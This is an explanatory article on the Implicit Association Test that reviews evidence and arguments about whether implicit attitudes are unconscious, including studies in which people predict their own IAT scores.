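# Whether implicit attitudes are unconscious: evidence that people can predict their own Implicit Association Test scores

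## What the Implicit Association Test measures, and why its results were called unconscious

In social psychology, an attitude is a tendency to evaluate something, such as a person, group or policy, favourably or unfavourably. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists measured attitudes with explicit measures, such as rating scales and questionnaires, on which people state their attitudes. With an implicit measure, researchers instead infer an attitude from how quickly or accurately people perform a task. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced the best known implicit measure, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. According to Kurdi and Banaji in *Implicit social cognition*, over 25 million volunteers have supplied data through Project Implicit, a website that offers versions of the test to the public.

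Many people who describe themselves as unprejudiced get IAT results that point to a preference for White over Black people. Psychologists, and later journalists and workplace trainers, came to call this unconscious bias, meaning an attitude that people cannot detect in themselves. Since 2014, experiments have cast doubt on that description by showing that people can predict the pattern of their own scores. Psychologists now disagree about how people do this. The dispute is easier to follow if "implicit" refers only to how an attitude is measured, not to whether the person is aware of it.

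### A race IAT, block by block

The participant sits at a computer with one finger on a left key and one on a right key. Faces and words appear one at a time, and the participant sorts each as fast as possible. A race IAT has four categories (White faces, Black faces, good words, bad words) and two keys, so in the critical blocks each key is used for two categories. The score compares response times under one pairing of categories with response times under the other. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* (Pennington, Ploszajski and colleagues, 2023) used the common seven-block form, with 20 trials in each practice block and 40 in each critical block.

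| Block | Task | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort faces | White | Black | 20 |
| 2 | Sort words | Good | Bad | 20 |
| 3 | Sort both (practice) | White or good | Black or bad | 20 |
| 4 | Sort both (critical) | White or good | Black or bad | 40 |
| 5 | Sort faces, sides swapped | Black | White | 20 |
| 6 | Sort both (practice) | Black or good | White or bad | 20 |
| 7 | Sort both (critical) | Black or good | White or bad | 40 |

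If the participant presses the wrong key, a red cross stays on the screen until they press the right one. Some participants see the two pairings in the opposite order, so that practice does not give either pairing an advantage. The original version had five steps and used first names instead of faces. Names such as Latonya, Tashika, Heather and Katie were mixed with words such as "lucky", "honor", "poison" and "grief".

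Someone who associates White with good can treat block 4 as a single easy task, pressing the left key for anything agreeable. In block 7 the same habit would lead them to press the wrong key, and resisting it slows them down. The raw result is the difference in response time between the two blocks. This result is relative, so a person who likes both groups but likes one more can produce the same difference as a person who likes one and dislikes the other.

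Raw milliseconds mislead, though. In the 1998 experiments the race effect averaged 179 ms, slightly more than the effect for flowers against insects. Once Greenwald and colleagues expressed both as effect sizes, the order reversed. Slow responders vary more from trial to trial, and large gaps come cheaply to them. Researchers therefore use the D score, which Greenwald (2003) introduced with his co-workers and which divides the gap by the spread of the person's own response times:

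D = (mean time in one pairing − mean time in the other pairing) ÷ standard deviation of the response times in both pairings

A participant might average 850 ms when "Black" and "good" share a key and 700 ms when "White" and "good" do, with a standard deviation of 300 ms. D would then be (850 − 700) ÷ 300 = 0.5, in the direction of a preference for White. With a standard deviation of 600 ms, the same 150 ms gap would give a D of 0.25.

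Project Implicit labels a score of 0.15 or above a slight preference, 0.35 or above a moderate one and 0.65 or above a strong one. Pennington and colleagues instead used statisticians' benchmarks for effect sizes, which are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. A score of 0.7 is therefore "strong" on the website but "moderate" by their rule, and the response times can't show which label is right.

### Where the claim of unconsciousness came from

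The word "implicit" came from research on memory. In a typical experiment, people glance through a list of words and later complete word fragments with whatever comes to mind. They tend to produce words from the list, even though they recall and recognise the list poorly. The earlier experience has left a trace that affects their answers but that they cannot report. Three years before the IAT was published, Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, applied this idea to attitudes. They defined implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that mediate favourable or unfavourable feeling, thought or action toward social objects.

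Under this definition, the person fails to identify the trace of an earlier experience, or its influence. A note to the definition describes a student who knows that she got a high grade in a course but does not suspect that the grade affects her answers on the end-of-term evaluation. She may still know that she liked the course. Another example is a telephone survey by Schwarz and Clore, in which people rated their lives as better on sunny days than on rainy ones, but the difference vanished when the interviewer first asked about the weather. Those respondents were wrong about why they felt as they did. The 1998 article used the same sense when it described implicit attitudes as automatic evaluations that influence people "without the performer's awareness of that causation".

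The broader claim, that people do not know the attitude itself, developed alongside the narrow one. Greenwald and Banaji also wrote about attitudes that a person is not conscious of when acting. In *The Social Unconscious*, Banaji, Lemm and Carpenter (2001) used "implicit" for any process that runs without conscious awareness and "automatic" for one that runs without conscious control. They conceded that researchers had often used such terms interchangeably and that they themselves had helped to create the confusion.

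The first race IAT seemed to support the broader claim. Twenty-six White students at the University of Washington took it and then rated Black and White people on scales between opposed adjectives, such as good and bad. Nineteen of them were neutral or favoured Black people on those scales, yet 18 of those 19 had IAT scores that favoured White people. Greenwald and colleagues wrote of the pervasiveness of "unconscious forms of prejudice", though they added a rival explanation, that the students simply knew the White names better. In the same article, they also recommended the IAT for a different reason, that it might reveal attitudes even "for subjects who prefer not to express those attitudes". People who prefer not to express an attitude know that they have it. Greenwald and colleagues had therefore suggested from the start that an IAT score might differ from a questionnaire because of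 either concealment or unawareness, and their data could not show which was responsible.

Implicit attitudes were called unconscious partly because of a mistaken inference. An explicit measure works only if people know their attitude, whereas an implicit measure works whether they know it or not. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski (2019) traces many claims of unawareness to this feature of the method and points out that it supports none of them. A bathroom scale also gives a person's weight without asking for it, but this doesn't show that the person didn't know it. An implicit measure can be used to look for unconscious attitudes, if there are any, but showing that the attitudes it finds are unconscious requires separate evidence.

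### The argument from low correlations

The usual evidence was a correlation, a number that runs from −1 to 1 and tells how closely the ranking of people on one measure follows their ranking on another. Across the race measures of the 1998 experiment it averaged only .14. A meta-analysis by Hofmann and colleagues in 2005, which pooled studies on many topics, gave an average of .24 between IAT scores and explicit measures. For the race test on Project Implicit, with data from some 1.5 million Americans, Kurdi and Banaji report .32. Set out in steps, the argument from these figures runs:

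1. People who were aware of the attitudes that the IAT measures would report them on an explicit measure.
2. What people report does not match their IAT scores.
3. So people are unaware of the attitudes that the IAT measures.

Greenwald and Banaji did not need this argument, because in 1995 they held that an attitude can count as implicit even when the two kinds of measure agree. They thought it was stronger evidence if an effect shrinks once people notice its source. But the argument from disagreement became a common one for unawareness, and both of its premises are weak.

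People may be aware of an attitude and still not report it. Jason Nier (2005) tested this with a version of the bogus pipeline, a procedure that leads participants to believe the researcher has equipment that can detect their true attitudes. Questionnaire answers correlated with IAT scores among participants who believed that the IAT accurately measured their racial attitudes, but Nier found no reliable relation among participants without that belief. The belief is very unlikely to have given participants a new attitude within one session. It more likely made them franker, although it may also have led some of them to think harder about what the test would show and to answer accordingly.

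Russell Fazio's MODE model (the letters stand for motivation and opportunity as determinants) explains when such frankness should fail. When someone encounters a person or thing, an evaluation comes to mind automatically if the association in memory is strong enough. What they then say depends on whether they have the motive and the opportunity to control how they express it. People answering a questionnaire about race usually have both, since most people do not want to look prejudiced and they can take their time. A speeded sorting task takes away much of the opportunity. The model therefore predicts low correlations between the two measures when people have both the motive and the opportunity to control their questionnaire answers, and higher correlations when they lack either.

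Several studies have found that implicit and explicit measures of prejudice correlate more strongly among people who care little about controlling prejudiced reactions. Gawronski acknowledges that someone who holds that implicit attitudes are unconscious can explain this result afterwards, but the MODE model predicted it. Reviews, including Brian Nosek's from 2007, find that the two kinds of measure differ more on topics where expressing a negative attitude is socially awkward, which also fits the model.

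Concealment cannot be the full explanation, however. The students in the 1998 study filled in their questionnaires alone in a booth and put them into an unmarked envelope, and the correlation was still .14. Results for gender stereotypes are even harder to explain this way. Kurdi and Banaji report that visitors to Project Implicit openly associate men with careers and women with the home, nearly as strongly on average as they do on the IAT, so they seem to be hiding little. Yet the correlation across individuals is .16, half of what it is for race.

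People may also notice a reaction and honestly not consider it their view. Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen included this possibility in their 2006 associative-propositional evaluation (APE) model. In the model, an object sets off associations, which produce a quick positive or negative feeling whether or not the person thinks it justified. To answer a question, the person turns the feeling into a proposition ("I dislike this group") and checks it against other beliefs, such as that it is wrong to judge people by their race. If the proposition conflicts with those beliefs and the person keeps them, he or she leaves the feeling out of the answer, but the IAT score still reflects the association.

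On this account, a man who feels brief unease and then marks "no preference" is reporting his considered opinion. He is neither lying nor unaware of the unease. *Implicit Bias ≠ Unconscious Bias* (2022), a post on psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, similarly argues that memory brings unwanted associations, including stereotypes and feelings, to mind, where people can notice them.

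The other premise, that reports do not match scores, assumes that the two measures could match, but they often cover different things. The Modern Racism Scale and the two other belief questionnaires in the 1998 experiment were about discrimination and diversity, while the IAT used first names and pleasant words. Gawronski notes that correlations rise when the explicit measure covers the same content as the implicit one, for example when both compare one group with another.

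Random error also drags every correlation down. Psychologists express the steadiness of a measure as its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is not random error, from 0 to 1. If two measures have reliabilities of a and b, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(a × b)

so that dividing the observed figure by the square root recovers an estimate of the true one. Suppose that the IAT has a reliability of .50, about what psychologists find when people take it again on another day, and the questionnaire one of .80. The average of .24 then becomes .24 ÷ √(.50 × .80) = .24 ÷ .63, or about .38. The answer depends a good deal on which reliability goes in. Comparing two halves of a single sitting gives higher values for the IAT; Pennington and colleagues print .88 with a 95% interval of .72 to .82, which cannot both be right. With .80 for each measure the corrected correlation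 is only .30.

Either way, the correction closes only part of the gap. With a questionnaire reliability of .80, the correction would raise the correlation from .24 to 1 only if the IAT's reliability were about .07, and it is much higher than that. Something besides random error separates the two measures. Lack of awareness is one possible explanation, along with motive, reflection, a difference in content, and a real difference in what they measure.

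Lack of awareness is not an especially strong explanation for low correlations between IAT scores and self-reported attitudes, given how much the correlation varies by topic. In 2005, Nosek calculated it for 57 pairs of things that people might prefer one of. It ranged from −.05 for men against women to .70 for the pro-choice against the pro-life position on abortion. If the attitudes that the IAT measures were unconscious by nature, the correlation for abortion ought to be low as well. People may be aware of some of these attitudes and not others, but then a low correlation doesn't show which, and awareness has to be tested directly, as experiments in which people predict their own scores try to do.

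### Whether the two measures capture one attitude

Schimmack goes further than critics who explain the gap between IAT and questionnaire scores topic by topic. He argues that both measure the same attitude, but that the IAT does so with much more noise. If so, people have no second, hidden attitude to be unaware of.

The dispute depends on latent variables, which are quantities that no single test measures cleanly and that researchers estimate from what several tests have in common. In the largest study of this kind, by Bar-Anan and Vianello in 2018, more than 24,000 people completed various implicit and explicit measures on three topics. According to Kurdi and Banaji, the data supported separate implicit and explicit attitudes on each topic, with latent correlations of .29 for self-esteem, .69 for race and .91 for politics. The correlations for race and politics are much higher than the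 raw correlations that started the argument. Schimmack reanalysed studies of this design and concluded that a model with a single attitude often fits at least as well as a model with two.

Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham replied to him in 2021, mainly disputing his conclusion rather than the pattern he based it on. They argued that several existing theories already allow an automatic response and a deliberate report to come from the same underlying attitude, and that the IAT's validity as a measure of automatic responses depends on more than its correlation with questionnaires. Their defence does not require those responses to be unconscious.

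In 2025 Axt and colleagues published an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers with opposed views design together. They estimated a latent implicit attitude from four tasks and found that it correlated .41 with the explicit attitude, which favours the view that the two are distinct. Schimmack objects, in Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, that two of the four tasks contributed almost nothing. Their loadings, which measure how strongly each task reflects the common factor, were .08 and .25, so the factor explains under 1% of the variation in one task and about 6% in the other. Two versions of the IAT therefore defined "implicit attitude" almost entirely. People differ in their skill at this kind of sorting task, whatever their attitudes, and those differences raise the agreement between two IATs, but Axt and colleagues' model attributed all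 of that agreement to attitude.

The objection is strong, but the alternative models have weaknesses too. In Replication Index, Schimmack fitted a model with one attitude behind all twelve measures in the study. It fitted poorly until he added three links between pairs of tasks, which he chose after seeing where the model failed. Another version assumes that the IAT and another implicit task are equally valid, which raises the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes from .41 to .74 (95% interval .56 to .92). By Schimmack's own figures, then, the two attitudes overlap heavily but are not identical, since the interval excludes 1.

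Neither outcome would show that implicit attitudes are unconscious. If there is one attitude, the questionnaire already measures it, so people can report it at least in part. If there are two, people may know both, just as they know how much they like coffee and how much they like tea, although neither predicts the other very well.

### The restatement of 2017

By 2017, Greenwald and Banaji, the psychologists who had written the 1995 definition, no longer wanted "implicit" to mean unconscious. In *The Implicit Revolution* (2017), they equate implicit with indirectly measured and explicit with directly measured. They consider this empirical meaning better justified than the conceptual one, in which implicit means unconscious, but admit that they sometimes lapse into the conceptual meaning. They add that neither kind of measure is a pure indicator of conscious or unconscious processes. For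 example, an American schoolchild asked to name the first president gives a direct report, but "George Washington" comes to mind with no more visible effort than a word that completes a word fragment.

Their interpretation of the weak correlations changed accordingly. They list three explanations: the measures capture different constructs, the research situation affects them differently, or at least one of them lacks validity. They do not explicitly list a lack of awareness. Under the third explanation, they suspect that in many cases the self-report is the measure that lacks validity.

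That suspicion is part of a wider doubt about introspection, which they kept. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued that people know the results of their thinking, such as their evaluations and intentions, but cannot directly observe the processes that produce them. Greenwald and Banaji now extend the doubt to the results. In their view, people who report a conscious judgement are constructing a theory from traces of past experience, and the theory may be wrong.

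## What it means to call an attitude unconscious

Psychologists and philosophers use "unconscious attitude" for several kinds of ignorance, and they often treat evidence of one as evidence of another. A manager may know that he dislikes a colleague but not know why. He may know why but not notice that the dislike makes him rate her work lower. Or he may not realize that he dislikes her until a friend who has watched him in meetings points it out.

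Stammers (2017), in *A Patchier Picture Still*, describes a common model in which implicit attitudes are unconscious, consist of associations, arise automatically, and are not avowed by the people who have them. These properties do not always occur together. For example, someone who is afraid of spiders flinches automatically but knows that she flinches. Gawronski points out that researchers in one tradition of work on implicit measures did not claim that people are unaware of their attitudes. Their work grew out of evaluative priming, a task in which a picture or word appears just before a good or bad word that the participant has to sort. They emphasised instead that attitudes come to mind unintentionally and are hard to control.

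### The attitude, its causes and its effects

In 2006 Gawronski, Hofmann and Wilbur distinguished between awareness of an attitude, awareness of its causes, and awareness of its effects on thought and behaviour. The respondents in the weather survey, for instance, knew how satisfied they felt but not why.

People often don't know what caused their attitudes or what effects those attitudes have, so this ignorance doesn't distinguish the attitudes that the IAT measures from any others. The philosopher Jacob Berger, in *Implicit Attitudes and Awareness*, gives the example of his belief that 2 + 2 = 4, which he holds openly even though he cannot say where he got it or list everything it leads him to do. People also sometimes notice the effects of attitudes that they would not report. In a 2001 study by Monteith and colleagues, more than half of the people taking an IAT noticed that their responses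 differed from how they thought they should respond.

If "unconscious" is to distinguish a special class of attitudes, people must be unaware of the attitude itself. In 2006 Gawronski and his co-authors thought that people could be aware of the attitude, and that the difference lay in their awareness of its effects. Gawronski and Corneille (2024) were more sceptical. In *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, they reviewed claims that people are unaware of their attitudes, of what causes them, or of how they affect behaviour, and found strong evidence "surprisingly scarce".

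It is hard to show that someone does not know something, so having little evidence that people are unaware does not mean they are aware. Two long disputes, one about causes and one about effects, show why it is hard.

### Causes: the surveillance task

People can be wrong about why they prefer something. Hall and Payne, in *Unconscious influences of attitudes and challenges to self-control*, describe a demonstration by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose the best of four virtually identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. None of the shoppers mentioned its position, and they talked instead about knit, weave and sheerness.

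Those shoppers saw where the stockings lay but did not realise that it mattered. A stronger claim is that people can form an attitude without noticing the events that cause it. Psychologists usually test this with evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something neutral because it has repeatedly appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. Some think the association forms whether or not people notice the pairing, while others think people must notice it and draw a conclusion from it.

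People who argue that attitudes can be conditioned without awareness often cite the surveillance task, which Olson and Fazio published in 2001. Participants play a security guard and watch for particular images and words in a stream of items on a screen. Among the other items, one Pokémon character always appears with positive words and images, and another with negative ones. Afterwards, participants prefer the character paired with positive items. Olson and Fazio found this preference even among participants who did not report the pairings at the end.

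The conclusion depends on who counts as unaware. Olson and Fazio asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual in how the words and pictures appeared, and whether these had been paired systematically. They classed people as aware only if they correctly described both pairings. Someone who wrote that one character kept appearing with nice pictures but didn't mention the other character counted as unaware.

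In 2021 Moran and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories. Under Olson and Fazio's rule they found a small preference among the "unaware" participants, but under three other rules they found none. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task*, reanalysed the data to find out why. The original rule excluded 8% of participants and left an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. A rule that also excluded anyone who mentioned a systematic pairing removed another 333 people, who had noticed part of the pattern. This brought the exclusions to 31% and left an effect of 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

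Kurdi and colleagues argue that what these people reported was enough to produce the preference consciously. Their argument is convincing for those who described one pairing, but less so for those who mixed up the two characters, because a conscious but reversed memory should have produced the opposite preference.

They then excluded everyone who counted as aware under any of the four rules. Among the 665 people who remained, the average preference was 0.00 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.10). A sample of that size had at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, the average in earlier published studies. Under a standard assumption about how large a real effect might be, the data favoured no effect by about 23 to 1. Under a reviewer's alternative assumption that any real effect would be very small, the ratio fell to 1.6 to 1. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against an effect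 as large as earlier studies had reported, but very weak evidence against a tiny one.

None of this proves that conditioning requires awareness. The four rules agreed poorly. Nearly half the participants had a combination of results that should not occur if the rules differed only in strictness. All four also test memory at the end of the session, by which time people may have forgotten a pairing they noticed earlier.

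The opposite error, classing an unaware participant as aware, can also occur. A participant who never noticed the pairings but now likes one of the characters may guess from that liking that it appeared with pleasant pictures. *Dissociating Contingency Awareness and Conditioned Attitudes* uses a simulation to argue that recent methods confuse memory with attitude and so favour the conclusion that awareness is necessary. It reports four studies that separate the two and presents them as evidence of unaware conditioning. The problem could affect Kurdi and colleagues' strictest analysis, because one of the four rules was based on asking participants to pick out the character that had come with positive items. It is less of a worry for the open questions, and with those the effect had already shrunk to 0.05.

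Even a clear success would have shown only that people can be unaware of why they like a Pokémon character. They could still know which one they like. The origin of an attitude that the IAT detects also need not be obscure. Stammers describes an experiment by Gregg and colleagues in which some participants read a sentence saying which of two fictional tribes was peaceful and which was savage, while others went through 240 pairings of the tribes with those qualities. The two groups showed equally strong attitudes on the IAT.

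### Effects: the Affect Misattribution Procedure

Hall and Payne think the evidence for unconscious influence is much better than the evidence for unconscious attitudes. In one of Payne's experiments, people memorised names typical of Black or White men, each paired with an occupation, basketball player or politician. They later recalled the occupations and rated how sure they were. Overall, greater confidence went with greater accuracy, but their errors were just as biased towards the stereotype when they were certain as when they were guessing.

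These participants presumably knew the stereotype but seem not to have noticed that it was filling gaps in their memory. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* accordingly reserves "unconscious bias" for cases where people do not realise that an association is affecting what they do, whether or not they know they have it. Payne's evidence is indirect, though, because participants rated their confidence in an answer rather than reporting whether a stereotype had swayed them.

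Researchers have asked that question directly with the Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP), an implicit measure that Payne and colleagues introduced in 2005. Participants see a picture, called the prime, and then a Chinese character they cannot read. They are told to ignore the picture and rate how pleasant the character is. People tend to rate characters more favourably after pictures they like, supposedly because they mistake their feeling about the picture for a feeling about the character.

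In 2023 Hughes, Cummins and Hussey reported that this effect was larger on trials where participants said that the picture had influenced them. Seven further experiments, with 2,350 participants, suggested that people may infer this influence from seeing that their rating matches the picture, so the finding might not mean that the AMP works mainly when people notice the influence. Participants showed the same pattern when they judged the influence of pictures on someone else, and even when the picture appeared only after the rating and so could not have affected it.

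The format of the question also affected what participants reported. When they had to press a key to report an influence, they reported one on 43% of the trials where rating and picture matched and 20% of those where they did not. When they had to press a key to deny an influence, the figures rose to 65% and 38%. Because the reports shifted this much with the format, they are a poor record of what participants noticed. These results undermine the argument that awareness drives the AMP effect, but they do not show that participants were unaware.

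It is also unclear whether misattributed feeling drives the effect. *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited* proposes that participants simplify the task to a yes-or-no question, "is it pleasant?", and use the picture to answer it. Small changes to the response options removed the effect in one experiment and reversed it in two others.

### Introspection and inference

Introspective access is knowledge of one's own mental state that does not rest on evidence another person could equally use. The alternative is inference, which means working out one's state from other information, such as past behaviour or what is usual in one's culture. For example, a participant might infer that a picture swayed her because her rating matches it. She may be right, but an onlooker could have reached the same conclusion in the same way. People can also learn about their own attitudes by inference.

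The philosopher Jules Holroyd distinguishes observational, inferential and introspective awareness. Holroyd argues that people have only observational awareness of the attitudes that implicit measures reveal, which means they learn of them by noticing their own behaviour. A man might realise that he keeps choosing the bus seat furthest from teenagers and conclude that he is wary of them. Neil Levy, another philosopher, similarly holds that people can know of such attitudes by inference but not by introspection. *Biased by our imaginings* argues that biases are unconscious imaginings, which people cannot detect by introspection, but grants that people can sometimes estimate their biases with some accuracy. Both claims can be true if people make these estimates by inference.

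Berger distinguishes conscious from unconscious attitudes by how a person's awareness of them seems to that person. When someone asks himself where his father lives, the answer "Main Street" just comes to mind, and he is aware of believing it without seeming to have worked it out. By contrast, a patient whose psychiatrist persuades him that he blames his father for all his problems may come to accept that he has this belief, but he knows of it much as he might know of a liver disease, from the symptoms and an expert's word. Berger calls awareness "subjectively unmediated" when it does not seem to result from inference or observation, and "subjectively mediated" when it does. He argues that people are disposed to have subjectively unmediated awareness of their explicit attitudes but not of their implicit ones.

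Berger does not claim that any awareness really is direct. King and Carruthers argue that people learn their own attitudes through the same process they use to work out what others think. Berger is sympathetic to this view and replies that people may not notice the process. Someone could therefore know their own attitude by inference, in Levy's sense, and still have what Berger counts as subjectively unmediated awareness of it.

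Many people with biased IAT scores deny being biased. Berger's main argument is that if they were aware of the bias in the same way as they are aware of their openly held views, they would be concealing something, and it is better to take people at their word unless there is a strong reason not to. He supports this with a 2005 study by Uhlmann and Cohen, in which men favoured male job candidates and then adjusted their account of the qualifications to fit the man they had chosen. Those who considered themselves most objective showed more bias.

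But unawareness of the attitude's effect could explain this result equally well. A man may know that he associates authority with men but not realise that this has biased his view of what the job requires. The study shows that people misjudge their reasons, but Berger's argument also requires that they are unaware of the attitude itself.

Stammers objects to Holroyd's view. In 2014 Hahn and colleagues found that people could predict their IAT results before taking the test. Since people cannot observe behaviour they have not yet performed, they may sometimes be aware of these attitudes in the way they are aware of their beliefs. Stammers offers this only as a possibility, and the argument is weak without more evidence.

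People often predict their behaviour from how they have behaved before. Someone who has got lost in every city he has visited can predict that he will get lost in the next, without introspecting on his sense of direction. A woman who has never taken an IAT may likewise predict her score from remembering whom she avoids on trains. She may also know that most people favour the young over the old and assume that she does too, which requires no observation of herself.

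The objection does succeed against a narrower view, that people discover these attitudes only by watching themselves take the test. It also raises the question of what counts as observation. Someone who feels a slight recoil when she looks at a photograph has evidence that nobody else has. She has introspective access to the recoil, but it is less clear that she has such access to an attitude. She may be inferring the attitude from the feeling, and she could infer the wrong one, for example by mistaking a recoil from the man's scowl for a reaction to his age.

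### Knowing a reaction and endorsing it

Levy answers Berger's argument about honesty by suggesting that people may know of a biased reaction but leave it out of their answers because they reject it. This fits the APE model. He cites a 2008 study by Ranganath, Smith and Nosek in which people took three implicit measures of attitudes toward gay people and separately rated their "gut reactions" and "actual feelings". The gut reactions were more negative than the actual feelings, and only the gut reactions corresponded well with the implicit measures. Hall and Payne conclude that people have some awareness of what implicit measures pick up and can report it when asked the right question.

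Berger replies that people who leave such reactions out are still not being completely forthright. Whether that is fair depends on the question. People answering a questionnaire about discrimination or school integration are giving their opinions on policy, so they hide nothing by leaving out passing feelings. They have less excuse for leaving those feelings out when the question is how warmly they feel toward a group.

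The study by Ranganath and colleagues separates knowing a reaction from endorsing it, but it does not show how people know the reaction. Some participants may have felt it, while others may have reasoned that gut reactions to gay people are generally less favourable than considered opinions and answered accordingly.

Rejecting a reaction is also different from doubting that one has it. Berger notes that people who infer that they have an attitude can question the inference, just as a patient can distrust a diagnosis. People who feel the reaction are less able to doubt that they have it, but they can still consider it unjustified and refuse to act on it.

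### Three people with the same bias

Three examples illustrate these distinctions. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla would all show a moderate preference for young people over old people on an IAT. Anna feels a twinge of dislike when she sees a photograph of an old man. Ben has felt no such dislike, but he takes the test and reads his result. Carla has felt nothing and hasn't taken the test, but she reasons, "I grew up here, so I probably have this bias."

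| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of the attitude? | Aware of the reaction, at least | Yes, if he believes the result | She has a correct guess |
| Aware of its causes? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | She has a theory, which may be right |
| Aware of its effects? | Not necessarily | Of one, on his sorting speed | Not necessarily |
| Basis | Introspection, at least of the feeling | Inference from a score | Inference from general knowledge |
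| Does it seem worked out? | No | Yes | Yes |

All three could truthfully say, "I'm biased in favour of the young," and a researcher who recorded only that sentence could not tell them apart. None of them has to endorse the bias. Anna may think her twinge unfair, and Ben and Carla may believe that old people deserve the same regard as anyone else.

Carla's position is the weakest because she bases her claim about herself on information about her town. If 80 of every 100 people who grew up there have the bias, her reasoning will be right 80% of the time, but a stranger who applied the same reasoning to her would be right just as often. She would have said the same thing if she were one of the other 20.

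Their positions can also change. Ben may start to notice twinges once the result prompts him to look for them. Carla may repeat her conclusion so often that it comes to mind without any sense of reasoning. Her awareness would then seem direct, as Berger describes, though it would still rest entirely on what she knew about her town.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers can test whether people are aware of an attitude itself by comparing what people say about their reactions with their scores on an implicit measure. Asking people to predict their scores before the test ensures that they can't base their answers on the results. People make these predictions quite accurately, and *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends the finding to different implicit measures and ways of asking.

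To test whether people are aware of what caused an attitude, researchers need to control the cause, as in conditioning experiments, and ask about it during learning, before people forget. Testing awareness of an attitude's effects requires varying its influence, measuring how much behaviour shifts, and checking whether people can tell when it has shifted. Onlookers should judge the same trials. If they do as well as the participants, the participants' reports may also be based only on what an onlooker can see.

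A similar comparison can test introspective access. The rival forecaster would know everything about a person that others could know, such as her background, her questionnaire answers and how similar people usually score. If the person predicts her own score better than the rival can, she is using something the rival lacks. If she does no better, she may still have introspective access, but her forecast is no evidence of it. Testing Berger's distinction requires a different kind of question, such as whether the answer simply came to mind or she had to work it out. Her reply would show how the awareness seemed to her, but wouldn't establish its actual source. The researcher would also have to ask separately whether she endorses the reaction.

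A correct forecast alone therefore shows only that a person had, or could work out, information that matched her score. She may have relied on a feeling, a memory or a generalisation about people like her. She also may not have thought about her reaction until the researcher asked, and a reaction that someone has never attended to is different from one she could not detect if she tried. A wrong forecast is no easier to interpret, because she may know her reaction well but misjudge how strong it will be on the test's scale.

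## Experiments in which people predict their own scores

Adam Hahn, Charles Judd, Holen Hirsh and Irene Blair published the first experiments of this kind in 2014. Most earlier researchers had judged awareness by how well explicit measures agreed with IAT scores. Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict the result of an upcoming IAT and, separately, to report how they felt about the groups it compared. A participant could therefore report equal warmth toward two groups and still predict that the test would show a preference for one.

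### The procedure

Gödderz (2023), in *Tell Me Your Biases*, describes the procedure in detail. (Alexandra Gödderz, who worked with Hahn on many of the later studies, also publishes as Goedderz.) Participants go through four stages:

1. They rate eight groups, one at a time, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The groups are Black, Latino, Asian and White people, celebrities, regular people, children and adults. The researchers then subtract one rating from another, so someone who gives White people 80 and Black people 70 has an explicit preference of 10 points for White people.
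2. They read a short text about spontaneous reactions and the IAT, and practise on a pair such as dogs and cats or insects and flowers.
3. They predict their results on five IATs: Black, Latino and Asian against White, celebrity against regular person, and child against adult. For each prediction, the screen shows all the photographs that the test will use, with one group on each side. Below them is a scale that runs from "a lot more positive" toward one group to "a lot more positive" toward the other.
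4. They take the five IATs.

The tests are shorter than the seven-block version, but participants still complete 720 trials in all. They practise sorting the good and bad words only once, for 20 trials, and then complete four blocks of 20, 40, 40 and 40 trials for each IAT. The comparison faces are always of White adults who are not celebrities, whether the label above them is "White", "Regular" or "Adult".

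Hahn and colleagues ran four studies with undergraduates at the University of Colorado, with 428 participants after exclusions. Participants in the first study predicted how they would perform on the task, for example which block they would find easier, while those in the other three predicted their "implicit attitudes". In the first two studies, the researchers told some participants that the IAT measures true attitudes and others that it measures associations learned from the culture. In the third, participants also predicted how the average student at their university would score. In the fourth, the researchers varied how much explanation of the IAT, and how much experience with it, participants got before predicting.

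People predicted the pattern of their scores well in all four studies, and none of these changes made a reliable difference to their accuracy. If people admitted to a bias only when they could blame it on their culture, those told that the IAT measures true attitudes should have done worse. If people made their predictions by working out from the mechanics of the task which block would slow them down, more explanation should have helped. The studies could have missed a small difference, so the result is not conclusive, but it suggests that participants were not relying mainly on technical knowledge of the test.

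### How accuracy is calculated

Hahn and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by the within-person correlation, which shows how well a person's predictions for several IATs match the pattern of that person's own scores. Suppose a participant predicts their scores on a seven-point scale, where 4 means no preference and higher numbers mean a preference for White people, regular people or adults. Positive D scores also indicate a preference for these groups.

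| IAT | Prediction | D score |
|---|---|---|
| Black–White | 5 | .40 |
| Latino–White | 5 | .30 |
| Asian–White | 4 | .35 |
| Celebrity–regular | 3 | −.05 |
| Child–adult | 2 | −.40 |

Her average prediction is 3.8 and her average D score is .12. To get the correlation, one takes each prediction's distance from 3.8 and each score's distance from .12, multiplies the two distances for each test, and adds up the five products. One then divides this sum by a term that adjusts for how widely the predictions and the scores are spread:

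r = Σ(prediction − 3.8)(D − .12) ÷ √[Σ(prediction − 3.8)² × Σ(D − .12)²] = 1.67 ÷ √(6.8 × 0.463) ≈ .94

She made one clear mistake. She predicted no preference on the Asian–White test, but her score there was higher than on the Latino–White test, where she had predicted a slight preference. The correlation is still high because she got the overall pattern right.

Her correlation would also be .94 if she had marked every prediction one point lower. She would then have predicted no preference between Black and White people, although her D score of .40 counts as moderate on Project Implicit's scale. Such errors don't affect the within-person correlation because it compares her predictions only with one another. Hahn and colleagues chose it because people may sense how their reactions differ from group to group without knowing what counts as "slight" or "strong" on a test. A between-person correlation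 depends on how different people use those labels, and it was lower in these studies.

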